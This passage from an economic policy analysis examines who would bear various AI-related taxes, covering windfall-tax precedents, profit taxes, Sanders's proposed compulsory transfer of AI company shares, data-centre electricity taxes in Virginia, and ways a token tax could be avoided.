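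ExxonMobil's German and Dutch subsidiaries challenged the contribution in court in December 2022, arguing that the EU had no power to impose it. EU countries normally have to agree on taxes unanimously, but they adopted this one by majority under emergency rules. The argument matters again because oil prices have risen. Six governments want the EU to study a new windfall tax, according to *EU Weighs Windfall Tax on Energy Profits* (Silva, 2026). Lawyers think it could again avoid national vetoes, according to *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (Euronews, 2026). An Oxford report, *Implications of the Energy Profits* (2022), predicted that fossil-fuel prices would stay volatile. If governments respond to every price rise with another one-off tax, investors will come to expect these taxes.

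### Banks in Italy and Spain

Banks also made unusually large profits when interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, because they charged borrowers more but were slow to pay savers more. On 7 August 2023 the Italian government announced a 40% tax on part of the increase in banks' net interest income, which is the interest they receive minus the interest they pay. Italian bank shares lost roughly €9 billion in value the next day, about three times what the government hoped to raise. Investors may have overestimated the bill, but they may also have feared more surprises.

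The government capped the tax within a day, and bank shares recovered part of the loss. Parliament then let banks avoid paying if they put two and a half times the tax they owed into reserves that they could not distribute to shareholders. All the large banks did this, so the tax raised almost nothing that year. The reserves may have made the banks slightly safer, but the tax did not pay for the mortgage help the government had promised.

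Spain's levies raised much more, about €2.9 billion in the first year, though the government had hoped for about €3.5 billion a year. For 2023 and 2024, large banks paid 4.8% of their net interest and fee income, and large energy companies paid 1.2% of their sales. Banks and energy companies challenged the levies in court.

Neither Spanish levy was based on excess profit. The energy levy was a tax on sales, so it would take 40% of the profit of a company with a 3% margin. The law prohibited companies from passing the cost on to customers, but that ban is hard to enforce because officials can't observe what a bank would have charged borrowers or paid savers without the tax.

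Spain's bank and energy levies were both meant to be temporary. Spain replaced the bank levy with a new tax at rates of 1% to 7%, and Parliament refused to extend the energy levy. Before that vote, the oil company Repsol had paused hydrogen projects in Spain, citing the prospect of a permanent levy.

### Why the results differed

Owners bore these taxes most clearly when companies could not raise their prices. American and North Sea producers had to accept the market price, and British regulators capped many utility bills. AI developers, in contrast, set their own prices.

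A windfall tax reduced output if producing more increased the tax owed. American oil companies owed more tax for each additional barrel, so they pumped less. The British tax gave utilities no reason to produce less, because nothing they did after July 1997 could change what they owed. It also raised as much as the government expected because the profits were already known, whereas American forecasters had to predict oil prices for a decade and were badly wrong.

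If a government taxes past profits more than occasionally, companies will come to expect it. Baunsgaard and Vernon therefore prefer a permanent tax on profits above a normal return, which collects more in good years without a new law. Investors can allow for it before they commit their money, and politicians have less reason to introduce a new tax when prices jump. At least 32 countries have such a tax on oil, gas or mining. Norway has had one since 1975, and in early 2022 its rate was 56%, with extra deductions for investment.

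Oil fields can't move, but companies can shift profits from patents and software to low-tax countries. Hebous and colleagues would apply an excess profits tax to every industry, because wartime governments found it extremely difficult to tell which companies had profited from the war. To limit profit shifting, they suggest calculating each company's worldwide excess profit and dividing it among countries according to the company's sales in each. They estimate that an additional 10% tax on excess profit would increase global corporate tax revenue by 16%. A country that did this alone would probably breach its tax treaties.

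## Who would bear a tax on AI profits or a compulsory transfer of shares?

Owners would probably bear most of a well-designed tax on AI profits, but in 2026 the tax would raise nothing from the leading developers because they make losses. A compulsory transfer of shares would take something valuable from those companies immediately. Current shareholders would bear most of it if they had not expected it, though Sanders's version would also make raising money by selling shares far more expensive for AI companies.

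### A company with large sales and no profit

Suppose an AI developer sells $10 billion of services in a year and spends $12 billion on computing, staff and research. It would owe nothing under a 21% tax on profit, but a 3% tax on revenue would cost it $300 million, which it would have to raise from investors or lenders. The next year its sales rise to $15 billion and its costs stay the same, so it makes $3 billion. US law lets companies deduct past losses from up to 80% of a later year's profit, so the developer could subtract its full $2 billion loss and pay 21% of the remaining $1 billion, or $210 million. The revenue tax would cost another $450 million. Over the two years, the profit tax would take 21% of the developer's $1 billion total profit, and the revenue tax would take 75%.

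A profit tax also gives the developer no reason to raise its prices. The monopolist in the earlier example would still earn the most by charging $60, even if it kept only 79% of its profit.

This holds only if the company can deduct every cost, including the return its investors need. US law comes close for AI, because companies can deduct equipment, software and most domestic research immediately. They can also deduct interest on money borrowed to pay for these, which can turn the tax into a subsidy for debt-funded projects. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider suggests phasing out the interest deduction for investment in AI or robots. That would bring the tax closer to a tax on rent alone.

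Some opponents of narrower AI taxes also prefer to tax profits. Leddy quotes Tax Foundation researchers who call a profits tax "better suited to capturing the economic gains from AI" than the Wyden and Warner plans to end tax breaks for data centres.

### Where AI's profits are going

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, were all still unprofitable in October 2026. The large technology companies that supply computing and distribute AI products are highly profitable. The tax breaks and effective tax rates that Ramzanali quotes imply that in 2025 Alphabet made about $140 billion of profit in the United States, Microsoft $100 billion, Amazon $89 billion and Meta $79 billion. Much of that profit comes from advertising, shopping and older software, so not all of it is rent from AI.

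Nvidia's profit comes much more directly from AI. But part of it depends on developers that spend more than they earn, so investors in those developers are in effect paying some of Nvidia's profit. If those investors stopped funding them, chip sales would fall and some of the apparent rent would disappear. Other gains from AI never become company profit, because they go to AI researchers as very high pay or to customers who would have paid more than they do.

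Developers could also stay untaxed for years after their products become profitable. Bogenschneider points out that companies that reinvest have little taxable income because deductions offset their earnings. A developer that earned $20 billion from its current model and spent all of it on the next one would owe nothing. Its shareholders could still become much richer as the share price rose, but would owe no tax on the gain until they sold. ITEP wants Congress to tax some of these gains as they build up, or when heirs receive the shares.

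### Evidence from ordinary corporate taxes

In Arnold Harberger's *The Incidence of the Corporation Income Tax* (1962), the starting point for most later work, owners of all kinds of capital share the burden. Suppose companies and untaxed businesses, such as farms and rental housing, both return 10%, and a tax cuts the companies' return to 8%. Investors move money out of companies until both return about 9%. Landlords, who owe none of the tax, then lose as much per dollar invested as shareholders do. Workers as a group lose little, because the country still has as much capital as before.

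In Harberger's model, investors cannot move money abroad. If they can, and do so to avoid the tax, workers are left with less equipment, produce less and earn lower wages. Studies of local taxes, which companies can escape by moving a short distance, find that workers bear a large share. *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?* (Suárez Serrato and Zidar, 2016) estimated that firm owners bear about 40% of US state corporate taxes, workers 30% to 35% and landowners the rest. A later comment on the paper identified an effect missing from its calculations and put the owners' share closer to 25%. *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch, 2018) used 6,800 changes in German municipal taxes and found that workers bear about half.

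Customers may also bear part of the tax through higher prices. Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2020), in *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices*, linked the prices of groceries and other household goods to corporate taxes in the states where they were produced, and estimated that consumers bear 31% of the tax.

None of these studies covers a situation close to a national tax on companies whose profits are largely rent. A company that earns 40% on its investment has little reason to leave the country when a tax reduces that return to 30%, unless it can earn the same rent elsewhere. In the German study, the effect on wages was close to zero at very large firms.

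Research on the 2017 federal tax cut is somewhat more relevant. *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff of the Corporate Income Tax* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2022) compared corporations that received the cut with similar businesses whose owners pay the tax on their profits. Earnings did not change noticeably for the lower-paid 90% of each firm's workers, but they rose for the top tenth, especially executives. Nvidia and Microsoft have no close equivalents in the comparison group, so the study is only indirect evidence about them.

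Highly paid staff are the most likely exception to the rule that owners bear a tax on rent. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) found that workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar that a valuable patent brought their firm, and that most of this went to the better-paid half of the workforce. If AI developers share their rents with researchers in a similar way, a profit tax would probably reduce researchers' pay.

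In the US, the Congressional Budget Office and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation both assign about 75% of the corporate tax to owners of capital and 25% to workers in the long run. A method that the Treasury published in 2012 is more useful for AI because it separates rent, meaning profit above the normal return, from normal profit. It attributes 63% of the tax to rent, which a company's own shareholders bear, and divides the other 37% equally between workers and owners of capital in general, so workers bear about 18%. Under the same method, workers would bear 5% of the tax on an AI company whose profit was 90% rent, and 40% of the tax on a data-centre operator whose profit was only 20% rent.

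### How much profit is normal?

Kelly's bill would tax the "excess profits" of AI firms, but Roll Call's account includes neither a tax rate nor a definition of normal profit. The definition could raise or lower the tax by billions of dollars. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion on $40 billion of capital, and the government takes half of the excess.

| Definition of normal profit | Normal profit | Excess profit | Tax |
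|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of capital | $2 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| 10% of capital | $4 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 20% of capital | $8 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% of capital, including $60 billion of past research and training | $10 billion | None | None |
| Average profit over four earlier years in which it only broke even | None | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The last two definitions matter most for developers. Accountants usually write off research and training costs in the year the company spends the money, so the balance sheet can greatly understate what investors put in. Counting those costs as capital eliminates the tax in this example. A baseline of past profits, like the one the EU used for energy companies in 2022, would count all the profit from a developer's first good year as excess.

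The prospect of a high return may also have persuaded investors to take the risk. Suppose they put $1 billion into each of five AI companies and four fail. The fifth must return $5 billion for them to break even. A tax that treats a 10% return as normal would count $3.9 billion of that as excess and take half, or $1.95 billion, leaving the investors with about $3 billion of their original $5 billion. If they expected this, they would fund fewer companies, and customers would bear part of the tax through less choice and slower progress. Partial refunds for failed companies would reduce the problem.

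The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, would combine a higher tax rate on excess profits with tax credits for investment and expensing, which lets companies deduct the cost of an investment immediately. Expensing makes the percentage chosen as a normal return matter less, because the immediate deduction is worth about as much to the company as deducting a normal return over many years.

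### Half of the company, or a third?

Press descriptions of Sanders's share levy don't make it entirely clear how much of each company the government would own. Slack-Jorgensen, in *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*, describes a transfer of "equity equal to 50% of their outstanding ownership interests." For a company with 100 million shares, that could mean issuing 50 million more, which would give the government a third of the new total.

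The bill text from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office rules this out, because the Treasury must hold half of all shares after the transfer. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, interprets the bill the same way. The table shows how each reading would affect a $100 billion company and a founder who owns a fifth of it.

| | Before the levy | Government gets a third | Government gets half, as in the bill |
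|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | None | 50 million | 100 million |
| Total shares | 100 million | 150 million | 200 million |
| Value of each share | $1,000 | $667 | $500 |
| Founder's stake | 20% | 13.3% | 10% |
| Value of founder's stake | $20 billion | $13.3 billion | $10 billion |

A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough to bring the government's stake to 60%, or 150 million new shares in this example.

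### What current owners lose and new investors demand

The levy gives the company no reason to raise its prices, because the most profitable price stays the same when half the shares change hands. If the levy comes as a surprise, the people who hold the shares that day lose half the value of their holdings and can't recover it from customers. Someone who buys a share the next day pays $500 instead of $1,000 and can expect the same percentage return as before.

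At OpenAI, the losers would include a charity, since the company's non-profit foundation held about 26% of it after a reorganisation in October 2025.

Investors usually hear about a tax before it takes effect. If they give a 50% levy a one-in-ten chance of becoming law, share prices should fall by about 5% straight away. People who sell at the lower price bear part of the tax even if Congress never passes it.

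Fear of a repeat has a more lasting effect. Suppose investors want to earn 10% a year and see a 5% chance each year of losing half of their holding. The investment would have to earn about 12.8% in years without a loss for them to expect 10% on average. They would therefore not fund a data centre that would have earned 11%, and the people who would have used it or worked there would lose too.

Even if it were never repeated, Sanders's levy would keep affecting investment. Any company whose AI receipts passed $200 million would owe it, so people who fund a start-up would know that success meant giving up half of the gain. A 50% profit tax with full deductions and refunds for losses would also take half of the gain, but the government would bear half of the cost, whereas under the levy investors would bear all of it.

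The rule that companies must match every later share issue would be especially expensive for existing private owners. Suppose the $100 billion company, now half public, wants to raise $10 billion for a data centre. It has to give the Treasury a free share for each one it sells, so it sells about 22 million shares at $450 and gives the Treasury another 22 million. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion. The Treasury's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, while the earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. Those owners break even only if the $10 billion data centre turns out to be worth $20 billion.

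The company could avoid this by borrowing or by spending past profits. But loss-making developers have no profits to spend and may find it hard to borrow enough, so the rule would be hardest on them. If they built less as a result, customers would share the cost of a levy meant to fall on owners.

The rule would also discourage companies from paying staff in shares. Private owners would bear the full cost of a $1 million share award but only half the cost of a $1 million cash bonus, because the Treasury, as half-owner, would bear the rest. The bill would apply the rule even to share options that staff received before the levy and exercised afterwards.

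### Why take shares at all?

Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, regard the public as a co-owner of AI and argue that a tax would protect its claim better than any other method. A co-owner with shares doesn't have to wait for profits, because a share price already reflects what investors expect a company to earn. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, calls the stock "far more valuable" than the profits, which is plainly true of companies that make losses. Shares in a parent company also carry a claim on its worldwide profits, including any it reports in low-tax countries.

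A common objection to taxing wealth is that officials can't reliably value private companies. This matters less when a company pays in shares, since half the shares are half the company whatever it is worth. The bill would also require the same mix of share classes that existing owners hold, so a company could not give the Treasury an inferior class.

Valuation becomes a problem again when the fund pays out 5% of its market value each year. For shares that don't trade publicly, the Treasury could use the price in the latest transaction. That price can be too high, because later investors often receive protections that other shareholders lack. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, estimated that reported valuations of large private start-ups were on average 48% above fair value. With an error of that size, a payout of 5% of reported value would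 be 7.4% of fair value.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders claims in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose money it had invested. But the public would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in their value. If prices dropped by 30%, the fund would lose $2.1 trillion and its annual payout would shrink from about $350 billion to $245 billion.

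Companies would almost certainly challenge the levy in court. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, which would be impractical for a tax on shares. The bill calls its levy an excise on AI activity, which Congress does not have to divide this way, and the Supreme Court accepted a corporate tax as an excise in 1911. Opponents could reply that a demand for half of a company's shares is really a tax on property, or that it takes property without compensation. Courts seldom treat taxes as takings, but a tax that also transfers half of the shareholder votes is unusual enough to make the outcome uncertain.

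Government control could change who bears the levy. American Action Forum objects that one commission would choose directors at rival AI companies, although US law generally bars the same person from the boards of two competitors. The bill bars the commission from coordinating rivals' conduct, but the directors it chose would all have to pursue the same goals. Customers would pay more if those directors discouraged price competition, while the private owners would lose more than half of their wealth if the directors held prices down or kept unneeded staff.

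Slack-Jorgensen notes a further conflict when regulators become shareholders, a concern the critic Tad DeHaven has raised. A safety rule that reduced AI companies' value by 10% would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion, so the government might be reluctant to adopt it.

Non-voting shares would avoid most of these objections and still give the public half of any dividends. But they would not let the public block harmful decisions, which Sanders's office presents as a main purpose of the bill. The bill relies instead on safeguards such as public voting records. It would also ban commissioners from owning AI shares and from working for AI companies for five years after they leave.

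Republicans have also pursued public stakes in companies. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen, according to American Action Forum, and Roll Call reported in June 2026 that Trump planned to discuss stakes with AI companies. Unlike a compulsory transfer, a voluntary sale at the market price would cost existing owners nothing, and taxpayers would take on the risk.

### Promises to share the profits

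AI companies could also make a binding promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed. The thresholds would be set as shares of world output. In the paper's illustrative version, a company owes nothing until its annual profit passes 0.1% of world output, which is now more than $100 billion. Shareholders would bear the cost, but they might agree to it early, while such profits still seem unlikely and the promise costs them little.

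Companies can abandon voluntary limits as the amount of money involved grows. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge covers only the founders' own money, and they will decide who receives it.

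## Who would bear a tax on chips, data centres and electricity?

A tax on AI's physical inputs would fall partly on chip makers, power companies and owners of well-connected land while those inputs are scarce. Once companies can build enough capacity, customers would bear most of a tax that applied everywhere. A tax in one state would fall mainly on that state's landowners and construction workers. Supporters of a compute tax include Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, and the economist Simon Johnson. Michel quotes Johnson as calling it a sensible option for slowing automation.

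### What a compute tax could count

A government could charge for the chips a company buys, the computation they perform, the data centre's receipts or the electricity it uses.

Suppose a data centre can do the same work with two older chips at $10,000 each or one new chip that costs $30,000 and uses half as much electricity as the pair. A 10% tax on chips adds $2,000 to the cost of the older pair and $3,000 to the cost of the new one, so it favours the less efficient choice. An electricity tax favours the new chip, but only weakly. If the older pair draws 1.4 kilowatts, a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate Virginia charges, comes to about $540 over four years of constant use. The new chip would halve that, but the $270 saved is small next to the $10,000 difference in price.

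A tax on computation would charge the same amount for the same number of operations, whichever chips performed them. A developer could reduce the tax by using a smaller model or training less. However, officials would have to count operations inside private machines, whereas utilities already meter electricity. A tax on receipts would not favour any particular chip or model.

Many local governments already tax servers every year as business property. Walczak writes in *State Taxation of Data Centers* that some companies respond by keeping old servers longer, or by delaying replacements until after the date when officials value the equipment. *A Novel IaaS Tax Model as Leverage Towards Green Cloud Computing* (2025) proposes a cloud tax based on servers' energy efficiency, because old, inefficient data centres can be the most profitable to run. This tax would encourage upgrades, but an efficient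 data centre would owe little even if its AI replaced many workers.

### While chips and power are scarce

Suppose a chip maker can produce 1 million chips this year at a cost of $9,000 each, and it can sell exactly that many at $30,000 each. The government then charges buyers a tax of $3,000 per chip. Buyers of the last few chips won't pay more than $30,000 per chip including the tax, so the maker has to cut its price to $27,000 or leave chips unsold. If it cuts the price, it bears the whole tax and still makes $18,000 on each chip.

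This works only if the maker has nowhere else to sell. If buyers in untaxed countries will take all the chips at $30,000, American buyers must pay $33,000 to get any. A US tax on chips could therefore fall on US data centres even during a shortage.

Power connections can't move abroad, and *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) describes access to power as the dominant constraint on where companies build. Suppose a data centre rents out computing for $12 million a year per megawatt of capacity, and its costs, including a normal profit and $0.3 million for land, are $10 million. The remaining $2 million is scarcity profit, which may go to the operator, the landowner or the owner of a nearby power plant, depending on which is hardest to replace.

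An electricity tax at Virginia's rate costs about $0.1 million a year per megawatt. It does not change how much computing the existing data centres can supply, so the price stays at $12 million and the scarcity profit falls to $1.9 million.

Some power plant owners have probably earned large scarcity profits already. In the PJM grid region, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres. Much of that money must have gone to owners of existing plants, because companies can't build many new ones within a year.

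Nobody knows how long the shortage will last. Ma studied US counties from 2010 to 2024 and found little change in new generating capacity for two years after a county's first data centre opened. The estimate rose sharply in the third year, but was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The shortage could last much longer in Virginia. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, found that meeting even half of the expected demand would take about one large new gas plant every two years for 15 years, if the state's clean-energy law is ignored.

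### Once companies can build elsewhere

When companies can build as much as they like, competition brings the price in the example down to $10 million per megawatt. If only one state charges the $0.1 million tax, its data centres can't raise their prices, because rivals elsewhere still charge $10 million. Landowners in that state may have to accept $0.2 million for their land instead of $0.3 million. If the tax were $0.4 million, even free land would not offset it, and companies would build in other states.

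| Situation | Annual price per megawatt | Who bears the $0.1 million tax |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity is scarce | $12 million, unchanged | Whoever earns the scarcity profit |
| Capacity is plentiful and one state taxes it | $10 million, unchanged | That state's landowners, and its workers if companies build less |
| Capacity is plentiful and every location taxes it | $10.1 million | Customers |

The workers at risk are mostly builders. JLARC reports that a typical data centre has about 50 full-time workers once it opens, but around 1,500 people on site at the height of construction.

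Companies can start to move fairly quickly. Buildings and electrical systems last more than 20 years, but Walczak notes that operators often replace AI servers after three years. An operator that can't move its building can still put its next servers in another state, though it would be reluctant to leave a scarce power connection unused.

Some data centres are also more tied to a place than others. Pan Fang and Greenstein (2025) found in *Where the Cloud Rests* that data centres serving outside customers clustered in cities despite higher costs, while cloud companies, which were more sensitive to costs, chose a few cheaper locations. A city's tax would therefore fall more on local customers, and a rural county's tax would be more likely to drive a cloud company away. Their data are from 2018 and 2019, before the AI boom made power scarcer.

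### Do tax exemptions attract data centres?

Most of the evidence on taxes and location concerns state sales taxes, which many states waive for servers. Walczak estimates that a $1 billion data centre would owe $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and $9.7 million a year after that, at the average combined state and local rate of 7.52%. The later figure is a sixth of the first, which implies that equipment lasts six years. If AI servers last only three years, the later bill would be about $19 million a year.

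The exemptions have become much more expensive. Virginia's was worth $928 million in fiscal 2023 (JLARC) and nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*, 2026). Texas expected to lose about $130 million in 2025 but later raised its estimate to more than $1 billion (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Georgia raised its forecast of the cost for fiscal 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion (AutoInformed, *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*). Fourteen other states don't disclose what their exemptions cost (States Newsroom, *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says*, 2026).

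Estimates of how much investment the exemptions attract differ widely between states. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) summarises a university study that concluded 70% of Georgia's data centres would exist without the exemption. In Virginia, JLARC and the state tax department attribute at least 90% of recent investment to the exemption, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

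These estimates suggest that ending the exemption could raise revenue in Georgia but reduce it in Virginia. Georgia gave up $474 million through its exemption in fiscal 2025. If 70% of that went to data centres that would have existed anyway, the state could have collected about $332 million from them, while losing only about $42 million in other taxes on the projects that the exemption attracted. In Virginia, each dollar of exemption comes with about 48 cents of other state revenue, according to JLARC figures cited by George Mason University (2026). If 90% of the investment depends on the exemption, ending it would bring in about 10 cents of each exempted dollar and put most of those 48 cents at risk.

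Virginia's 90% seems high for a state with the world's largest data-centre market, a strong fibre network and many nearby customers. Loudoun County alone expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centres this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). Companies evidently accept large local tax bills in a place that is hard to replace.

But exemptions can influence where companies build. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, Walczak (2026) recounts that Virginia was losing projects to North Carolina and other states by the late 2000s, and recovered after it offered an exemption. Today 38 states either exempt new data-centre equipment or have no general sales tax, so companies could avoid one state's tax on that equipment by building in another state. They could not avoid a federal tax by moving within the United States.

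States may also be subsidising the least useful projects. Brookings research quoted in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) suggests that subsidies may matter most for the facilities that create the fewest jobs.

### Virginia's electricity tax so far

Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption in 2026 and added the electricity tax, which runs from July 2026 to June 2028. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) explains that the state can keep at most $600 million a year from the tax. That is less than a third of what the exemption was worth in fiscal 2025, so the industry still receives far more from the exemption than it pays in the new tax.

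Five months is too short to show whether the tax has changed where companies build, because a building takes 12 to 18 months to construct. Even in the long run, the effect may be small. JLARC found that companies compare costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site, so a two-year tax should matter little unless they expect the state to renew it. In February, when the state Senate was proposing to end the much larger exemption, the head of Dominion Energy, Virginia's biggest utility, still expected strong growth in demand from data centres, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The forecast came from a company that sells power to data centres, but it fits what the theory predicts for a period of scarcity.

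Companies' threats to leave have also become less convincing because other states are considering restrictions or moratoriums, as E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports. If it becomes harder to build elsewhere, the owners of Virginia's data centres will bear more of the tax.

Existing contracts may determine who pays at first. *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), a note by the law firm Williams Mullen, advises owners, operators and customers to check their contracts. A tenant whose lease passes on energy taxes will pay the Virginia tax until the lease ends, even if the landlord would have to absorb it in a new lease.

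The cap also weakens the incentive to save power. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax reaches the $600 million cap when data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant draw of 6.2 gigawatts. Above that, the state refunds the excess in proportion to what each company paid. A company can still lower its share by using less power, but the industry as a whole owes no more tax when its total use rises.

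### The case against taxing inputs

Walczak argues in a paper for the National Taxpayers Union that sales-tax exemptions for servers are not subsidies, since most states treat factory equipment the same way. Forty-six states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no sales tax. A farmer may use data centres to monitor crops, a cereal maker uses them to plan production, and a grocery chain uses them to run its tills and track stock. A tax on servers would therefore raise the cost of cereal at several stages, even in states that exempt groceries from sales tax.

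This is the production efficiency argument applied to computing. It is sound, but the effect on cereal would be tiny at current rates. The electricity tax in the earlier example raises the cost of computing by 1%. If computing makes up 2% of the price of cereal across all stages, passing the tax on in full would raise its price by 0.02%.

Michel adds that AI development would move abroad, and quotes the economist Brian Albrecht, who argues that AI is a bad thing to tax because of the same features that worry people, such as mobile infrastructure that easily replaces labour. This is a strong objection to a heavy tax in one country over the long run, but it is weaker while power is scarce, because a company that gives up a good grid connection may wait years for another.

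The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects to taxing computing like tobacco, because AI also contributes to medical research, translation and engineering.

Supporters can reply that data centres impose costs on their neighbours. If a data centre raises the price of other people's electricity and its operator pays nothing for this, computing is too cheap, and a charge equal to that cost makes production more efficient. But this justifies a charge only as large as the local cost.

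### Do data centres raise other people's bills?

The evidence on whether data centres raise household electricity bills conflicts. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centres reduced average US electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Much of a household's bill pays for fixed costs such as power lines, and a large new customer can share them. They estimate that the 160% growth in data-centre capacity in the average household's state between 2019 and 2024 cut residential prices by about 6%.

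To test whether data centres cause electricity prices to change, Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, which they argue affected where data centres were built but did not otherwise affect electricity prices. Planned highway length predicts data-centre growth fairly weakly, but a test designed for weak predictors still rules out a price increase. Two of the three researchers work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds.

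A Georgia Tech study that Hong describes found that electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data centre began operating. Both results could be right if data centres lower average prices across a state but raise them nearby by straining the local grid. Watten and colleagues also warn that shortages could reverse their result, and the jump in PJM's costs suggests that this has happened in some places.

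JLARC found that Virginia's data centres were paying the full current cost of serving them, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's electricity bill by 2040. It was less worried about water. Most of the data centres use no more water than a large office building, though a few use much more.

### Paying for the grid or paying displaced workers

A charge for local costs should vary with those costs. Ohio requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, according to Faivre and Cen. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 60 pays for 85 megawatts, so other customers are less likely to pay for power lines that it requested but did not use. Virginia's regulators have also created a separate rate class for very large electricity users.

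Virginia's electricity tax is a poor match for local costs. Haner points out in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* that a data centre that generates all its own power pays the same rate as one that strains the public grid. The state Senate had instead proposed a fee on diesel generators of $35 to $45 per kilowatt, depending partly on emission standards. This would have rewarded cleaner generators, but it was meant to raise $582 million from machines that JLARC says produce less than 4% of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide pollution.

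An electricity tax to fund help for displaced workers would need a different rate from one that covers a data centre's costs to other electricity customers. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre runs constantly, earns $1 billion a year and adds $4 million a year to other customers' bills. A tax of about 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cover the $4 million, and it should fall to zero if the company starts paying that amount through its electricity rates. If Congress wanted 3% of the data centre's receipts for displaced workers, it would need $30 million, or about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, companies would spend too much on saving electricity, even in places where their use of it cost other customers nothing.

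The money should also go to displaced workers rather than the data centre's neighbours. A call-centre worker in Ohio could lose a job to a model running in Virginia. Electricity use is a poor guide to job losses, because a data centre that streams films uses power without replacing anyone.

Virginia instead uses its revenue to help lower health insurance rates for 200,000 residents. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give the state an incentive to want more data centres. The cap limits that incentive, because once the tax raises $600 million a year, another data centre adds nothing to the total.

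## Could the tax be avoided, and would it slow innovation?

A tax on AI sales would be fairly hard to avoid if it covered every company that sells to American customers, though firms that run their own models could still avoid it. A rate of 2% to 10% would probably delay ordinary firms' use of AI by days or weeks. The bigger risk is that developers would invest less in new models.

### Changing what counts as a token

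Developers decide how their models split text into tokens, so they could reduce a fixed tax per token by fitting more text into each one. If each token held twice as much text, a document would use half as many tokens and the tax on it would halve. A percentage tax is harder to avoid this way, because the developer would have to double its price per token to earn the same income, and the tax per token would double too.

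A fixed tax per token would also tax the same text more in some languages than in others. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) reports the writer David Friedman's objection that Mandarin needs two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages 10 to 15 times as many. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on a million-token English document would be 50 cents. The same document would be taxed $1 to $1.50 in Mandarin and $5 to $7.50 in one of those less common languages.

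A developer could also stop selling tokens and charge for each finished task. In a *New York Times* interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar proposes taxing the higher of two amounts, so that companies gain nothing by "rapidly changing the definition of a token." Under H.R. 10044, a developer would owe at least 3% of its AI revenue, whatever it called its products. However, companies would have to keep two sets of records, and the Treasury would have to value tokens that nobody bought.

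*Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), an article published before the bill, suggested measuring computing power as well as tokens. Irwin and colleagues accept that computing power may be easier to audit, but point out that a developer that halved the computation used to produce the same 1,000 tokens would owe half as much tax on computing power, even though the AI replaced as much human work as before.

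### Hiding AI inside another product

A software company could reduce its tax on AI revenue by including AI in a product that people buy for other reasons and assigning less of the price to the AI. Suppose an office suite costs $30 a month and the AI in it is worth $10. If the company priced the AI at $1 and everything else at $29, a 3% tax on AI revenue would fall from 30 cents to 3 cents.

The token calculation in H.R. 10044 would recover most of the difference if it covers all tokens processed, since 2% of $10 is 20 cents. But tax officials would have to show that the AI was worth $10. They could look at what the developer charges outside customers for the same model, although large customers often get discounts. They would have no such price for a model the company sells to nobody else.

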